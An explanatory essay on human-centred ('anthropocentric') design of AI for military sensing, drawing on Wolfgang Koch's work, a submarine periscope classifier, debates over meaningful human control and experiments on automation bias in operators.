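# Anthropocentric Design of AI for Defence Sensing and the Review of Its Research and Development

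## What is AI for defence sensing, and what does anthropocentric design mean?

Defence sensing is the collection and interpretation of radar, camera, infrared, sonar and radio-signal data for military use. Operators and commanders rely on the resulting situation picture, a display of the objects detected around a ship, an aircraft or a headquarters, with their likely identities and movements. Armed forces have used computers to build these pictures for decades, and software now does a growing share of the interpretation. The JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, says in its handbook for commanders that AI is already shaping warfare because operations are too fast and too large for people to handle with manual methods alone.

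In defence sensing, "AI" covers more than neural networks trained on examples. Wolfgang Koch, a physicist and the chief scientist of the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, uses the term for a whole family of algorithms. His 2022 paper, *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, includes both models learned from data and statistical methods that start from a mathematical description of the problem. The older statistical methods remain useful because training data are scarce in defence. Koch told Jürgen Dickmann of Driving Vision News in June 2026 that where experts can already describe a process precisely, it is usually better to use that knowledge than to relearn it from data.

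### One contact, from camera to situation picture

*An Augmented Reality Periscope for Submarines with Extended Visual Classification* (Breitinger, Clua and Fernandes, 2021) describes how submarine officers in the Brazilian navy use an optical periscope to find out which ships are nearby. The officer sweeps the horizon for 30 seconds to check only for hazards, then spends 20 seconds on each contact (an object someone has noticed but not yet identified). In that time the officer estimates the angle of the ship's bow, measures its distance with a split-image rangefinder, and uses the distance and the ship's top speed to calculate when to look again. The mast stays above the water throughout, where an enemy may spot it. The researchers built a prototype that moves part of this work into software. The submarine can stay deep while it tows a float carrying a 360-degree camera, and the officer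 watches the video in a virtual-reality headset.

The chain begins with light falling on the camera. AI plays no part yet, but people have already determined much of what it will receive. The designers put the camera 40 centimetres above the water, and the software processes only the part of the panorama that the officer selects by head movement, so it does not mark a ship behind the officer until the officer turns round.

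The next step is detection, which separates possible objects from sea and sky. The researchers retrained YOLOv4, a publicly available neural network, on simulated images of ships viewed from just above the waves. The network divides an image into a grid and proposes boxes for each cell. For each box, it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object and, if it does, how likely each type of object is. Multiplying the two gives a confidence score. Someone has to choose the minimum score at which the software draws a box. Lowering this threshold shows the officer more false alarms, such as boxes around waves and clouds, while raising it causes more missed detections, where real ships go unmarked.

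On 19,800 simulated test images, the network missed 13 ships and drew 24 false boxes. The test was easy because the researchers had made four altered copies of every simulated image before splitting the collection at random, so nearly every test image had a close variant in the training set. They attribute the good score partly to this resemblance. Every test image also contained a ship, so the test could not measure how often the network marks something on an empty sea. Even at the simulated rate, the network would draw a false box in about one of every nine 45-second scans at two frames a second, the conditions of the officers' trial.

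Classification labels the object, and YOLOv4 does this in the same pass as detection. The prototype has five labels, which are container ship, ferry, frigate, passenger ship and yard ship. It has no label for a fishing boat, so the network will either miss the boat or give it one of the five labels. The officer contributes knowledge of objects that the labels don't cover.

The prototype uses the ship type named by the network to calculate the distance. The rule is D = f × H / P, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the known height of that type of ship, and P the height of the box in the image. Suppose f is 2,000 pixels, the box is 20 pixels high, and the network has labelled the ship as a type 30 metres tall. The calculated distance is 3,000 metres. If the ship is really of a type 20 metres tall, it is 2,000 metres away, so the wrong label has added a kilometre to the distance.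 The optical rangefinder has the same weakness, since the officer has to enter a height there too, but an officer who has guessed the height knows it was a guess. As Breitinger and colleagues describe them, the prototype's boxes show the ship type and the distance in metres, but not the score.

The Brazilian prototype stops at this point. A full system then tracks each contact. Its software matches each new detection with the position where an earlier contact should now be, and estimates course and speed from the sequence. Tracking lets the system keep following a ship while a wave briefly hides it. It can also fail, for instance when two ships cross and the software swaps their labels, and an operator who has watched both may be the only one to notice.

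Sensor data fusion then combines the track with other sources into one estimate of what is present and where. At sea, one such source is AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. Crews can switch it off or falsify it, which is why *Vessel classification for naval operations* (2021) proposes classification from camera images as a complement. Combining independent sources gives a more precise estimate than either source alone. If one source puts a ship at 2,000 metres, give or take 200, and another at 2,300, give or take 100, the standard method weights each by its precision and arrives at 2,240, give or take about 90. But if the software counts the second report twice because it arrived by two routes, that report's margin shrinks from 100 metres to about 70 without any new information. Engineers call this data incest, and Koch lists it among the causes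 of invalid situation pictures. People decide which sources to include, and when a ship looks like a frigate but broadcasts as a ferry, they have to judge whether the cause is a software error or deception.

The commander sees a symbol on a screen with a type, a position and a course, and decides what to do about it, usually without having seen the pixels. In *AI-based Defense Systems* (2021), an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch warns that algorithms always produce some artefacts, which are objects that do not exist, or have blind spots, where they miss objects that do. On the commander's screen, both errors look like part of a normal picture.

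### Confidence scores and the person in the loop

A confidence score is useful to an operator only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About nine in ten contacts marked 0.9, for example, should be labelled correctly. Breitinger and colleagues tested their network on real photographs of the five ship types, and it identified each one correctly, with scores between 0.92 and 0.99. A handful of correct answers cannot establish calibration, however, because that takes hundreds of cases, including hard ones.

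Good calibration does not help much if the categories are wrong for the user. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) describes a network that outputs a probability for each of 14 ship types taken from AIS codes. One type combines dredgers, military vessels and sailing boats, so a score of 95 per cent for it does little to help a naval officer tell whether the ship is military. Verbal terms for probability have the same problem. According to Koch, military reporting procedures already use "possibly" for under 30 per cent, "likely" for 30 to 90 and "probable" for anything above. "Likely" therefore covers both a contact that is probably something else and one whose identification is almost certain.

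Engineers can also use the confidence score to divide the work between the classifier and a person. MIT's *Human-machine teaming dives underwater* describes a classifier for an underwater vehicle. When the classifier has low confidence in a label, it sends the object to a human diver with a box around it and a question, and the diver confirms or corrects the label. This depends on calibration, because the diver never sees an object that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

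A separate question is how much authority the person has, which most discussions describe with two phrases. With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. In the periscope example, an officer in the loop would confirm each contact before it entered the situation picture, while an officer on the loop would delete bad contacts after they appeared automatically. The terms are not used consistently. Koch (2024), in an essay on the ethics of information fusion, applies "human in the loop" to an operator who can overrule an automatic combat decision, which many others would call *on* the loop. It is therefore safer to ask what the person can do and how many seconds they have to do it. Neither arrangement by itself prevents missed detections, because the officer cannot approve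 or veto a ship that the software has not reported.

### Anthropocentric design

Anthropocentric design starts from the people who must understand, decide and answer for the result, and fits the machine to them. Koch bases it on responsibility, which he argues only persons can bear, and sets engineers three tasks: to build automation that people can master mentally and emotionally in every situation, to find technical principles that make responsible use easier, and to guarantee that human decision makers keep the upper hand in information, decisions and options for action. For the periscope, designers would begin with what an officer must judge in 20 seconds, such as whether a distance estimate depends on a doubtful identification of the ship's type, and work back to the display, the network and the training images.

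Koch uses "anthropocentric" to mean something close to the opposite of "human-like". Giving a periscope a friendly voice to announce its contacts would not make it more anthropocentric. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, he insists that assistance systems are and will remain "something", however sophisticated, while a person is "somebody". He also complains that people credit machines with human and even superhuman qualities in public debate.

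Anthropocentric design requires more than a convenient screen layout, though a bad layout can ruin a system. Koch (2024), who uses the term "humancentric design", rejects treating ethics like ergonomics, as an extra that is welcome so long as it does not limit the weapon. The distance formula shows why layout is not enough. A display could show "Frigate, 3,000 m" legibly and in the right place, and the officer would still not know that the distance depends on the label "Frigate".

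Anthropocentric design shares much with two established disciplines, human-centred design and human-systems integration. Human-centred design, the subject of the international standard ISO 9241-210 (BSI, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*), aims to make interactive systems usable and useful by focusing on users and their needs and requirements. Anthropocentric design does this too, but also considers people who may never use the system yet will be accountable for the results, such as the commander or the official who approved it. Human-systems integration is the engineering discipline that plans for people together with the equipment. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* (the US Department of Defense took the new name in 2025) lists seven parts: how many people a system needs, what skills they must have, how they are trained, how well the equipment fits human abilities,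 whether it is safe to work with, how it protects its crew from attack, and what living conditions it gives them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) combines the two disciplines. Its provisions on human-systems integration direct a programme's lead systems engineer to use human-centred design from the definition of the system through to its test and evaluation. Most of the working methods therefore already exist, and Koch mainly adds a reason for using them and a view of whom they are for.

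The word "anthropocentric" has an older use in engineering. The EU's research database CORDIS records work on "anthropocentric production systems", which are factories organised around skilled workers, with technology chosen to suit them.

### Where the pairing with review comes from

The link between anthropocentric design and the reviewing of research and development comes from the abstract of *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion* (Koch, February 2023). The abstract lists seven topics: algorithms, data, programming skills, computing devices, "the inevitable anthropocentric design", "the reviewing of R & D efforts necessary", and the joining of different dimensions into a system of systems. It doesn't define either quoted phrase or explain how the two are connected. *Modelling of measuring systems* (2024), a paper on measurement science, repeats the list in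 almost the same words.

The order of the list goes back to September 2020, when General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, named seven building blocks of AI. The Department of Defense's *Ethics Play Important Part in AI Development, Vice Chairman Says* (2020) gives them as algorithms, data, software, computing, ethics, engagement with industry and international cooperation. Koch (2023) credits Hyten for seven "pillars" of air combat in a set of slides from March of that year, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, but lists "Anthropocentrism" in place of ethics and "Push, Pull, Realize" in place of engagement with industry. The abstract puts the reviewing of research and development sixth, where the slides have "Push, Pull, Realize". Koch therefore probably had in mind something broad, about how research reaches the armed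 forces, and others probably developed the idea into a stage-by-stage check of a programme against human-centred requirements. This is a natural development, because a design principle is likely to be lost during a programme if nobody checks it.

### The stages of a programme

Countries divide defence programmes differently, but Koch's sequence of research, development, procurement, deployment and use is recognisable in most of them. In research, scientists find out whether an idea works. In development, engineers turn it into a system that meets stated requirements, and test it. Procurement is the purchase, deployment brings the equipment to the units, and use lasts until the armed forces retire it, often decades later. Between stages there are usually review gates, where someone examines the evidence and decides whether to continue, change or stop the work. Some questions need to be addressed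 before the late gates. Koch told Dickmann that one major German drone programme failed because regulatory approval and the certification of algorithms had not been considered from the outset.

Programme managers use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that grew out of work at NASA in the 1970s, to describe how far a technology has come. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. By level 4 a component works in the laboratory, and by level 6 a prototype works in conditions resembling those of real use. Level 7 requires a prototype in the operational setting, level 8 a finished and qualified system, and level 9 proven service. Breitinger and colleagues' periscope probably belongs around level 5. They filmed a real navy ship from their float in rain and poor light. However, the navy had no safety procedure for the device and did not allow a trial on a submarine, so 19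 officers tried it on land with recorded video.

The technology readiness scale suits a radar antenna better than a neural network. An antenna changes little after it reaches level 9, whereas a learned model, as Koch points out, needs continuous retraining or it goes out of date and performs worse. Strictly speaking, each retraining gives the armed forces a new component with no record of service. The scale also leaves out the officer using the technology, so a periscope could reach level 9 while its users routinely misread distances. Engineers have devised a companion scale, human readiness levels, to address this.

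## Why should human responsibility govern the design?

If officers kept misreading distances on a periscope that had passed every technical test, Wolfgang Koch would consider the responsibility of the people who designed, certified and bought it, not just that of the officers. He argues for anthropocentric design for the same reasons, which start from what it means to be responsible.

### From responsibility to design

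The word "responsibility" comes from the courtroom, where a judge asks someone to respond to questions about their actions. In his 2022 paper, Koch reasons that such questions make sense only if the person acted freely, so responsibility presupposes free will. A responsible person also tries to act well when the rules don't cover a situation or contradict each other, so Koch doubts that anyone can reduce responsibility to a formal procedure.

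Responsibility in this sense connects three parties: those who bear it, those they bear it for, and the authority they answer to. A frigate commander, for example, may have to decide whether a radar contact is an attacking aircraft. The commander is responsible for the crew, and for the passengers if the contact turns out to be an airliner, and may later have to justify the decision to a superior or a court. Each of the three parties has to be a person or a group of people. The software that produced the radar track cannot care about the crew or justify itself to the court. In Koch's terms, it is "something" and not "somebody". Koch and Matter (2024), in *Who Decides What to Do?*, also reserve responsibility for humans, arguing that only humans have the capacity for freedom. Koch concludes that responsible system design is anthropocentric "by definition".

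I would not lean on the definition, and neither does the rest of Koch's case.

If only persons can answer for what a system does, then some person must answer for it, but the definition alone does not show that this person must understand the display or have time to act on it. A defence ministry could satisfy the premises by appointing an officer to take the blame. The argument also needs a principle of fairness that Koch leaves implicit: nobody can justly answer for something they could neither foresee nor influence. With that principle added, the conclusion follows, because designers determine much of what a commander can foresee and influence.

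Koch includes designers among those responsible. His list runs from research and development through certification to the conduct of operations, so an engineer who sets a detection threshold that filters out small boats has to answer for that choice.

This argument lies behind his three engineering tasks:

1. **Mastery.** Koch asks for emotional as well as mental mastery because a commander under attack may understand the situation picture perfectly well and still be too frightened to question it. His proposed demonstrator therefore has air force personnel search for enemy air-defence vehicles, with and without AI, under stress as realistic as a simulation can make it.
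2. **Design principles.** One candidate is a minimum probability below which a system cannot attack automatically. Koch sees the difficulty with it, which is that such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. He also accepts that some legal principles, such as proportionality, resist translation into an algorithm.
3. **Superiority.** Koch wants people's superiority over the machine to be "full" and guaranteed at all times, which makes this the hardest of the three to defend.

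### Innere Führung

Much of this comes from Innere Führung, a doctrine of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The term is officially translated as "leadership development and civic education", and the doctrine dates from the founding of the Bundeswehr in the 1950s. General Wolf von Baudissin and the other founders wanted the opposite of the Wehrmacht, the armed forces of Nazi Germany. In his 2024 essay, Koch describes their ideal as the "citizen in uniform", who serves under a mandate from parliament and must respect the dignity of opponents as well as comrades.

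Baudissin wrote that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons become, the more the people behind them need to know what they are doing. In 1957 he welcomed automation because it would free people for work that suits human beings. He also expected soldiers at the lowest level to solve their part of a problem on their own initiative, within the commander's overall intention. Koch's three tasks are largely an attempt to meet these expectations through engineering.

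The inheritance poses a problem because the founders were committed Christians. Koch's essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation itself quotes a pope on human nature shortly before concluding that ethically aligned engineering "must be anthropocentric". In a 2024 Ethics and Armed Forces interview, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, Koch wonders whether the doctrine's foundations still hold when perhaps half of all soldiers belong to no church.

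In the same interview, Ansgar Rieks, a retired deputy chief of the German Air Force, raises the more practical question of whether a brigade commander should intervene when a squad goes round a tree on the wrong side, which AI can now let the commander watch. Giving the commander better information may take away the squad leader's initiative, which Baudissin wanted to protect. A design team therefore has to decide whose responsibility it is supporting before it decides who sees which information.

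### Law and performance as other grounds

Many people want human control without sharing Koch's view of the person. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish distinguish *meaningful* human control, which is about meeting legal and ethical obligations, from *effective* human control, which is about how well the system performs and whether the operation succeeds. Boardman had drawn this distinction earlier with Butcher.

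Fraunhofer VVS's *AI in Weaponsystems* (2020) attributes legal responsibility to humans because they program and employ the systems. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* bases the state's responsibility on the commander's duty to authorise weapons lawfully. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, adds that the law of war requires only that commanders reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and has never required the weapon to have intentions. This is a good reason to build predictable sensing systems and to tell commanders where they fail, but a weaker reason to care about what an operator can bear emotionally.

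In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory recommend human-centred design partly because present AI is poor at understanding context. They place responsibility for ethical behaviour on the human-AI system as a whole rather than on the AI.

But taking control away from people sometimes improves performance, as one of their own examples shows. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Insisting on the pilot's "full superiority" of decision in those seconds would be perverse. Rieks gives a similar case, the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. He says the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems would have prevented it if a human controller had not intervened.

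Meaningful control and effective control therefore support the same design only up to a point. Where the machine does better alone, someone who cares only about performance can remove the person, but Koch has to assign that person's responsibility elsewhere.

### Machine speed and accountable responsibility

Koch considers "accountable responsibility" more fundamental than keeping a human in or on the loop. He accepts that fully automated weapons may be justified and sometimes even necessary, but he requires that the overall design always leave a distinct "somebody" responsible.

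This is also Koch's reply to the objection that machine speed leaves no time for judgement. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a frigate, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, would reach it in about 67 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds per contact, as on the Brazilian periscope, could judge three contacts in that time and do nothing else. In the interview, Koch describes frigates whose defences against such missiles assess threats and assign weapons automatically. The commander is responsible for switching these defences on, and would not do so when arriving in Kiel during its sailing festival. Other people set the parameters earlier, during research, development and mission planning.

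In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen develops the same idea by distinguishing mission autonomy (what a system should do and within what limits) from platform autonomy (what the machine does within those limits). People keep control of the mission even when the platform acts alone. The philosopher Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. Schraagen replies that if a weapon then behaves in ways its programmers did not intend, its testers did not do their job.

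That reply relies heavily on testing, and Schraagen also says that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use. Advance control can justify automation only to the extent that somebody can foresee the situation. The reply is therefore convincing for a ship's last defence against missiles, where targets are fast and rarely confused with anything else. It is much less convincing for a weapon that searches a wide area for a general class of target, because the people who set its limits cannot know everything it will meet.

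### Vague terms and impossible guarantees

"Meaningful human control" is a vague term. Boardman and McNeish list a range of competing phrases, and states have not agreed on a definition. Koch himself says in the interview that people can interpret the term as flexibly as any legal term.

A NATO research group has tried to make human control easier to test by drafting sample system requirements for six dimensions of it. One requires a system to give trained users "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. Each programme has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable. A lenient programme could still choose a convenient figure, but if it specifies 20 seconds, a tester could show that officers need 40. The phrase "emotionally able to master each situation" seems harder to replace with a figure.

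A definition can also be too strict. Schraagen cites the legal scholar Crootof, who warns that requiring full awareness of the target area and the means to abort every attack would exclude entire classes of precision-guided weapons and might increase civilian deaths.

A worse problem with Koch's demand for "full" superiority of information is that nobody can meet it if it is taken literally. Armed forces use sensor fusion because no person can process all the data. Koch's own work lists false objects, blind spots and enemy deception among the dangers, and his 2024 essay calls full explainability an unfulfillable promise. An enemy may also jam the link between an operator and a distant sensor.

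A more modest reading fits better with what he says elsewhere. In that essay he asks for a situation picture that is as reliable as possible and is presented with its limitations, so that people have "known unknowns" to reason about. *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?* (Koch and Keisinger, 2024) compares the relationship between people and AI to that between a hunter and a hunting dog. The hunter does not know what goes on inside the dog but has learned when to rely on it.

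The comparison is helpful, though a classifier, unlike a dog, can change overnight when it is retrained. Filler's standard seems more usable. It holds that a commander who cannot explain when and under what conditions a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. To meet this standard, the commander needs knowledge of the system's limits, which testers can supply, but does not need to be better than the system at everything it processes.

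### Who takes the blame?

Another objection is that a programme may include a person mainly to absorb blame. Boardman and McNeish report that diplomats discussing autonomous weapons call this *nominal human control*. The person satisfies a policy requirement but lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens. The researcher Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

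An operator with real authority can also be in an unfair position. Rieks describes a lose-lose situation in which investigators ask operators who followed bad AI advice why they trusted it, and operators who rejected good advice why they ignored an excellent system.

Koch's insistence on a distinct "somebody" could make these problems worse if that person is always the most junior one present. The remedy is to match responsibility to authority. Filler makes developers responsible for foreseeable design limitations and biases, operators for judgement in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the legal and institutional framework. If an officer had only four seconds to approve a track, whoever decided that was enough time would then bear much more responsibility than the officer.

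Filler goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. This is persuasive for the frigate, since a navy can record who set the parameters and who switched the system on. It is less persuasive when many reasonable decisions combine to cause harm. Rieks remembers aviation incidents in which a technical defect coincided with an operational failure, and it was extremely difficult to trace responsibility to a single point. Civil aviation deals with this through very high reliability and insurance, but Koch thinks liability for damage is not enough in military operations.

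Even so, an institution can decide beforehand who accepts the remaining risk. Filler wants every risk acceptance, design trade-off and shortcut to be traceable to an identifiable person. When asked in June 2026 how an authority could approve a system whose behaviour nobody can prove deterministically, Koch told Dickmann that a legal framework can enable use as long as responsibilities are clearly defined, including accountability for training data.

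### Does ethical design legitimise the weapons?

Some critics think appeals to responsibility make objectionable weapons look respectable. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, describes a panel at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington whose speakers seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and to assume that the responsible powers would use them responsibly. Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, regard talk of "responsible AI in the military domain" as an evasive manoeuvre by major powers, armed forces and the arms industry.

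Koch and Keisinger reply that a general ban on military AI would leave Western countries militarily inferior, deprive them of defences against AI-enabled weapons and make attacks less precise, but they support outlawing lethal weapons that are completely removed from human control. Their arguments against a general ban concern policy and depend on disputed predictions about what adversaries would do and how precise the weapons would be. The argument from responsibility cannot settle them. In *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, Koch similarly writes that research in his own field, information fusion, does not address whether defence systems should be developed, or with what capabilities.

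The critics also have reason to be suspicious of the institutions. Airbus Defence and Space, which has a commercial interest in Europe's Future Combat Air System, set up the project's ethics working group with Koch's institute in 2019. The group includes people from churches and think tanks, but broad membership does not make it independent. A better sign of independence would be a project that the ethical analysis had stopped or substantially changed. Koch's principles allow for this, since he calls the military use of technically uncontrollable technology immoral in itself.

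### Without the philosophical premises

Someone who doubts free will, or rejects Koch's Christian picture of the person, can still accept most of his design programme. The law needs people who can foresee what a system will do, and good performance usually depends on operators who notice when the system is wrong. Either reason is enough to support his recommendation that defence projects include verifiable analyses of technical controllability and personal accountability from the beginning. Part of his case for emotional mastery also holds without those beliefs, because frightened or exhausted operators make mistakes.

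The claim that machines can *never* be responsible does depend on the philosophy. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* suggests that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, the law might treat those weapons like organs of the state, so that the state would answer for their conduct. A lawyer could accept that arrangement, but it would not provide Koch's distinct "somebody".

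If the only reason to keep an officer involved in identifying ships is to catch classifiers' mistakes, that reason weakens as classifiers improve. Koch's reason does not depend on the error rate. A programme that adopts his requirements only for the sake of performance should therefore expect to defend them again each time the software improves.

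## How well do people judge sensor data with AI help?

The value of keeping a naval officer on watch to catch a classifier's mistakes depends largely on how often officers catch them. That depends on the officer's skill, the display, and the rarity of hostile contacts, which matters more than most people expect.

### Rare targets

Even a surveillance system with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if hostile contacts are rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 95 per cent of the hostile contacts and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 hostile contacts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The operator will receive about 109 alerts, of which fewer than one in ten will be for hostile contacts.

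The system is working as specified. Harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one, so most alerts are false even when the error rate for harmless contacts is small. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only half a real alert to the list on average. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right more than nine times in ten but would miss every attacker.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, separates an observer's *sensitivity* from its *decision threshold*. A percentage of correct answers mixes the two together. Each contact gives the observer, whether a person or a program, some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile contacts give more evidence on average than other contacts, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and the decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which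 the observer labels a contact hostile.

If the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve of the same width, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The measure of the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero when the threshold is midway between the groups and rises as the observer demands more evidence. For this system, d′ is 1.64 + 2.33, or 3.97, and c is 0.34.

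Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Only a better sensor, algorithm or observer raises d′. Here is the same system at three thresholds:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts | Hostile contacts flagged | Hostile contacts missed | A miss is this many times as costly as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 109 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 18 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 12 |
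| 0.01% | 60% | 7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 |

The last column shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for each threshold to be the best choice. It is derived from a standard rule, which is to say "hostile" when the evidence is at least k times as probable from a hostile contact as from a harmless one. Here k is the ratio of harmless to hostile contacts, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. A programme that accepts the first row has in effect decided that missing an attacker is about 260 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be right for a frigate in wartime, but it is a commander's judgement, and an engineer tuning a network can easily make it without noticing.

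### Long watches

People also have thresholds for reporting an object, and they seem to search less well when objects are rare. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, had people mark small solar installations on aerial images. The annotators missed installations more often than they marked something that was not there, and they did worse where installations were scarce. They worked without AI and were not under fire.

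People miss more targets the longer they watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed submarines, asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours and report the few occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists still disagree about the reason. Some think that continuous monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, and others think that the mind wanders because so little happens. Part of the decline may also occur because watchers learn that almost nothing is a target and stop reporting doubtful cases. Rest breaks would help tired operators but would do less to correct this change in reporting.

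When software takes over the search, the operator's job becomes watching for the software's mistakes, which are also rare. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because no alert came. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias erodes people's ability to control an AI system meaningfully, even when the procedure keeps them in the loop.

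### Finding the hostile ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, gave 126 people recruited online a simplified radar screen. On each trial, one of six ships was either hunting the participant's own ship or shadowing it. Participants steered their ship to see which one responded, then identified that ship and its behaviour. Every ship moved at random about a quarter of the time. In the team's earlier experiments, unaided people got only about half the answers right. For 16 trials, an algorithm highlighted the ship most likely to be hunting or shadowing. The algorithm was right 87 per cent of the time, and the participants using it were right 75 per cent of the time.

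Participants would have done better by always following the aid. When they picked the right ship, they also named its behaviour correctly in 93 per cent of cases, so accepting every highlighted ship would have given them a score of about 81 per cent. They followed the aid on 87 per cent of all trials, and on 71 per cent of the trials where it was wrong. Based on those averages, they rejected correct advice on about 9 trials in 100 and wrong advice on only about 4.

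The researchers removed the aid for the last two trials, and participants did worse than they had before first using it. Two trials are weak evidence, but the result should worry a navy, because an enemy may jam its data links and leave operators without the aid.

Half the participants also saw a line of text explaining the highlight, for example by giving the number of a ship's recent moves that matched shadowing. They trusted the aid more than the others did, at 5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale, but they were no more accurate and no better at spotting when the aid was wrong. Patton and colleagues plausibly suggest that the explanation added nothing because people could already recognise the behaviour once something had drawn their attention to the right ship.

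### When explanations help

Explanations did improve decisions in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In this experiment, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. They had 25 seconds for each choice and advice from a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed the recommender's scores for each vehicle on speed, fuel and the risk of discovery, and the factors it had taken into account, such as rain. With the fuller display, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

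Students rejected wrong advice hardly more often with the chart than with the plain display. When the recommender had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, and students could have noticed this by comparing the chart with the map, but few more caught the error. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity to good and bad advice rose, but their threshold also moved towards agreement. Almost all of the gain came from missions where the recommender was right.

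The result may differ from that of the ship experiment because these students received a calculation they would otherwise have had to do themselves. If so, a programme should check whether each proposed explanation saves the operator work or supplies a fact the operator lacks. Higher trust ratings are a poor substitute for this check, since Patton and colleagues obtained them with no gain in accuracy.

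About half the students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. They knew that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" 60 per cent. The labels were accurate and the students used them, but overall they did no better than students without labels. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the label changed how readily they rejected advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

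The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias when they dealt with ice on their aircraft. The low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. But advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth following if the operator knows nothing more. Calibrated confidence scores may therefore not help an operator much unless they also separate good advice from bad widely enough to justify a different action, or to prompt a check that the operator has time to carry out.

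### Learning how far to trust a classifier

Without a label, operators have to learn a system's reliability from experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students sorted ships into six types with automated advice. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be correct. The advice's true reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90 per cent to 30. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes, and the students gave too much weight to the latest result.

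The model that fitted best assumes that a person keeps two running estimates. Each changes after every ship by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 for correct advice and 0 for wrong advice, and α is the speed of learning. People normally go by the slow estimate, and switch to the fast one when the two are far enough apart.

In one group of students, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average gap needed for switching between them was 0.31. Suppose someone with these values believes the classifier is 80 per cent reliable. After one mistake, their stated belief falls to 78 per cent. After a second mistake in a row, it falls to 34 per cent, because the gap now exceeds 0.31 and they switch to the fast estimate. One correct answer then brings it back to 76 per cent. Students varied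 a great deal, and this model was not the best for all of them, but it shows how two unlucky errors in a row could lead an operator to switch off a good system.

The students learned the truth about every ship within seconds, an advantage that operators at sea mostly lack. An officer who classifies a distant contact as a fishing boat may never find out what it was.

### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military identification. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

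People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five in practice, where guessing between the two options would average 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

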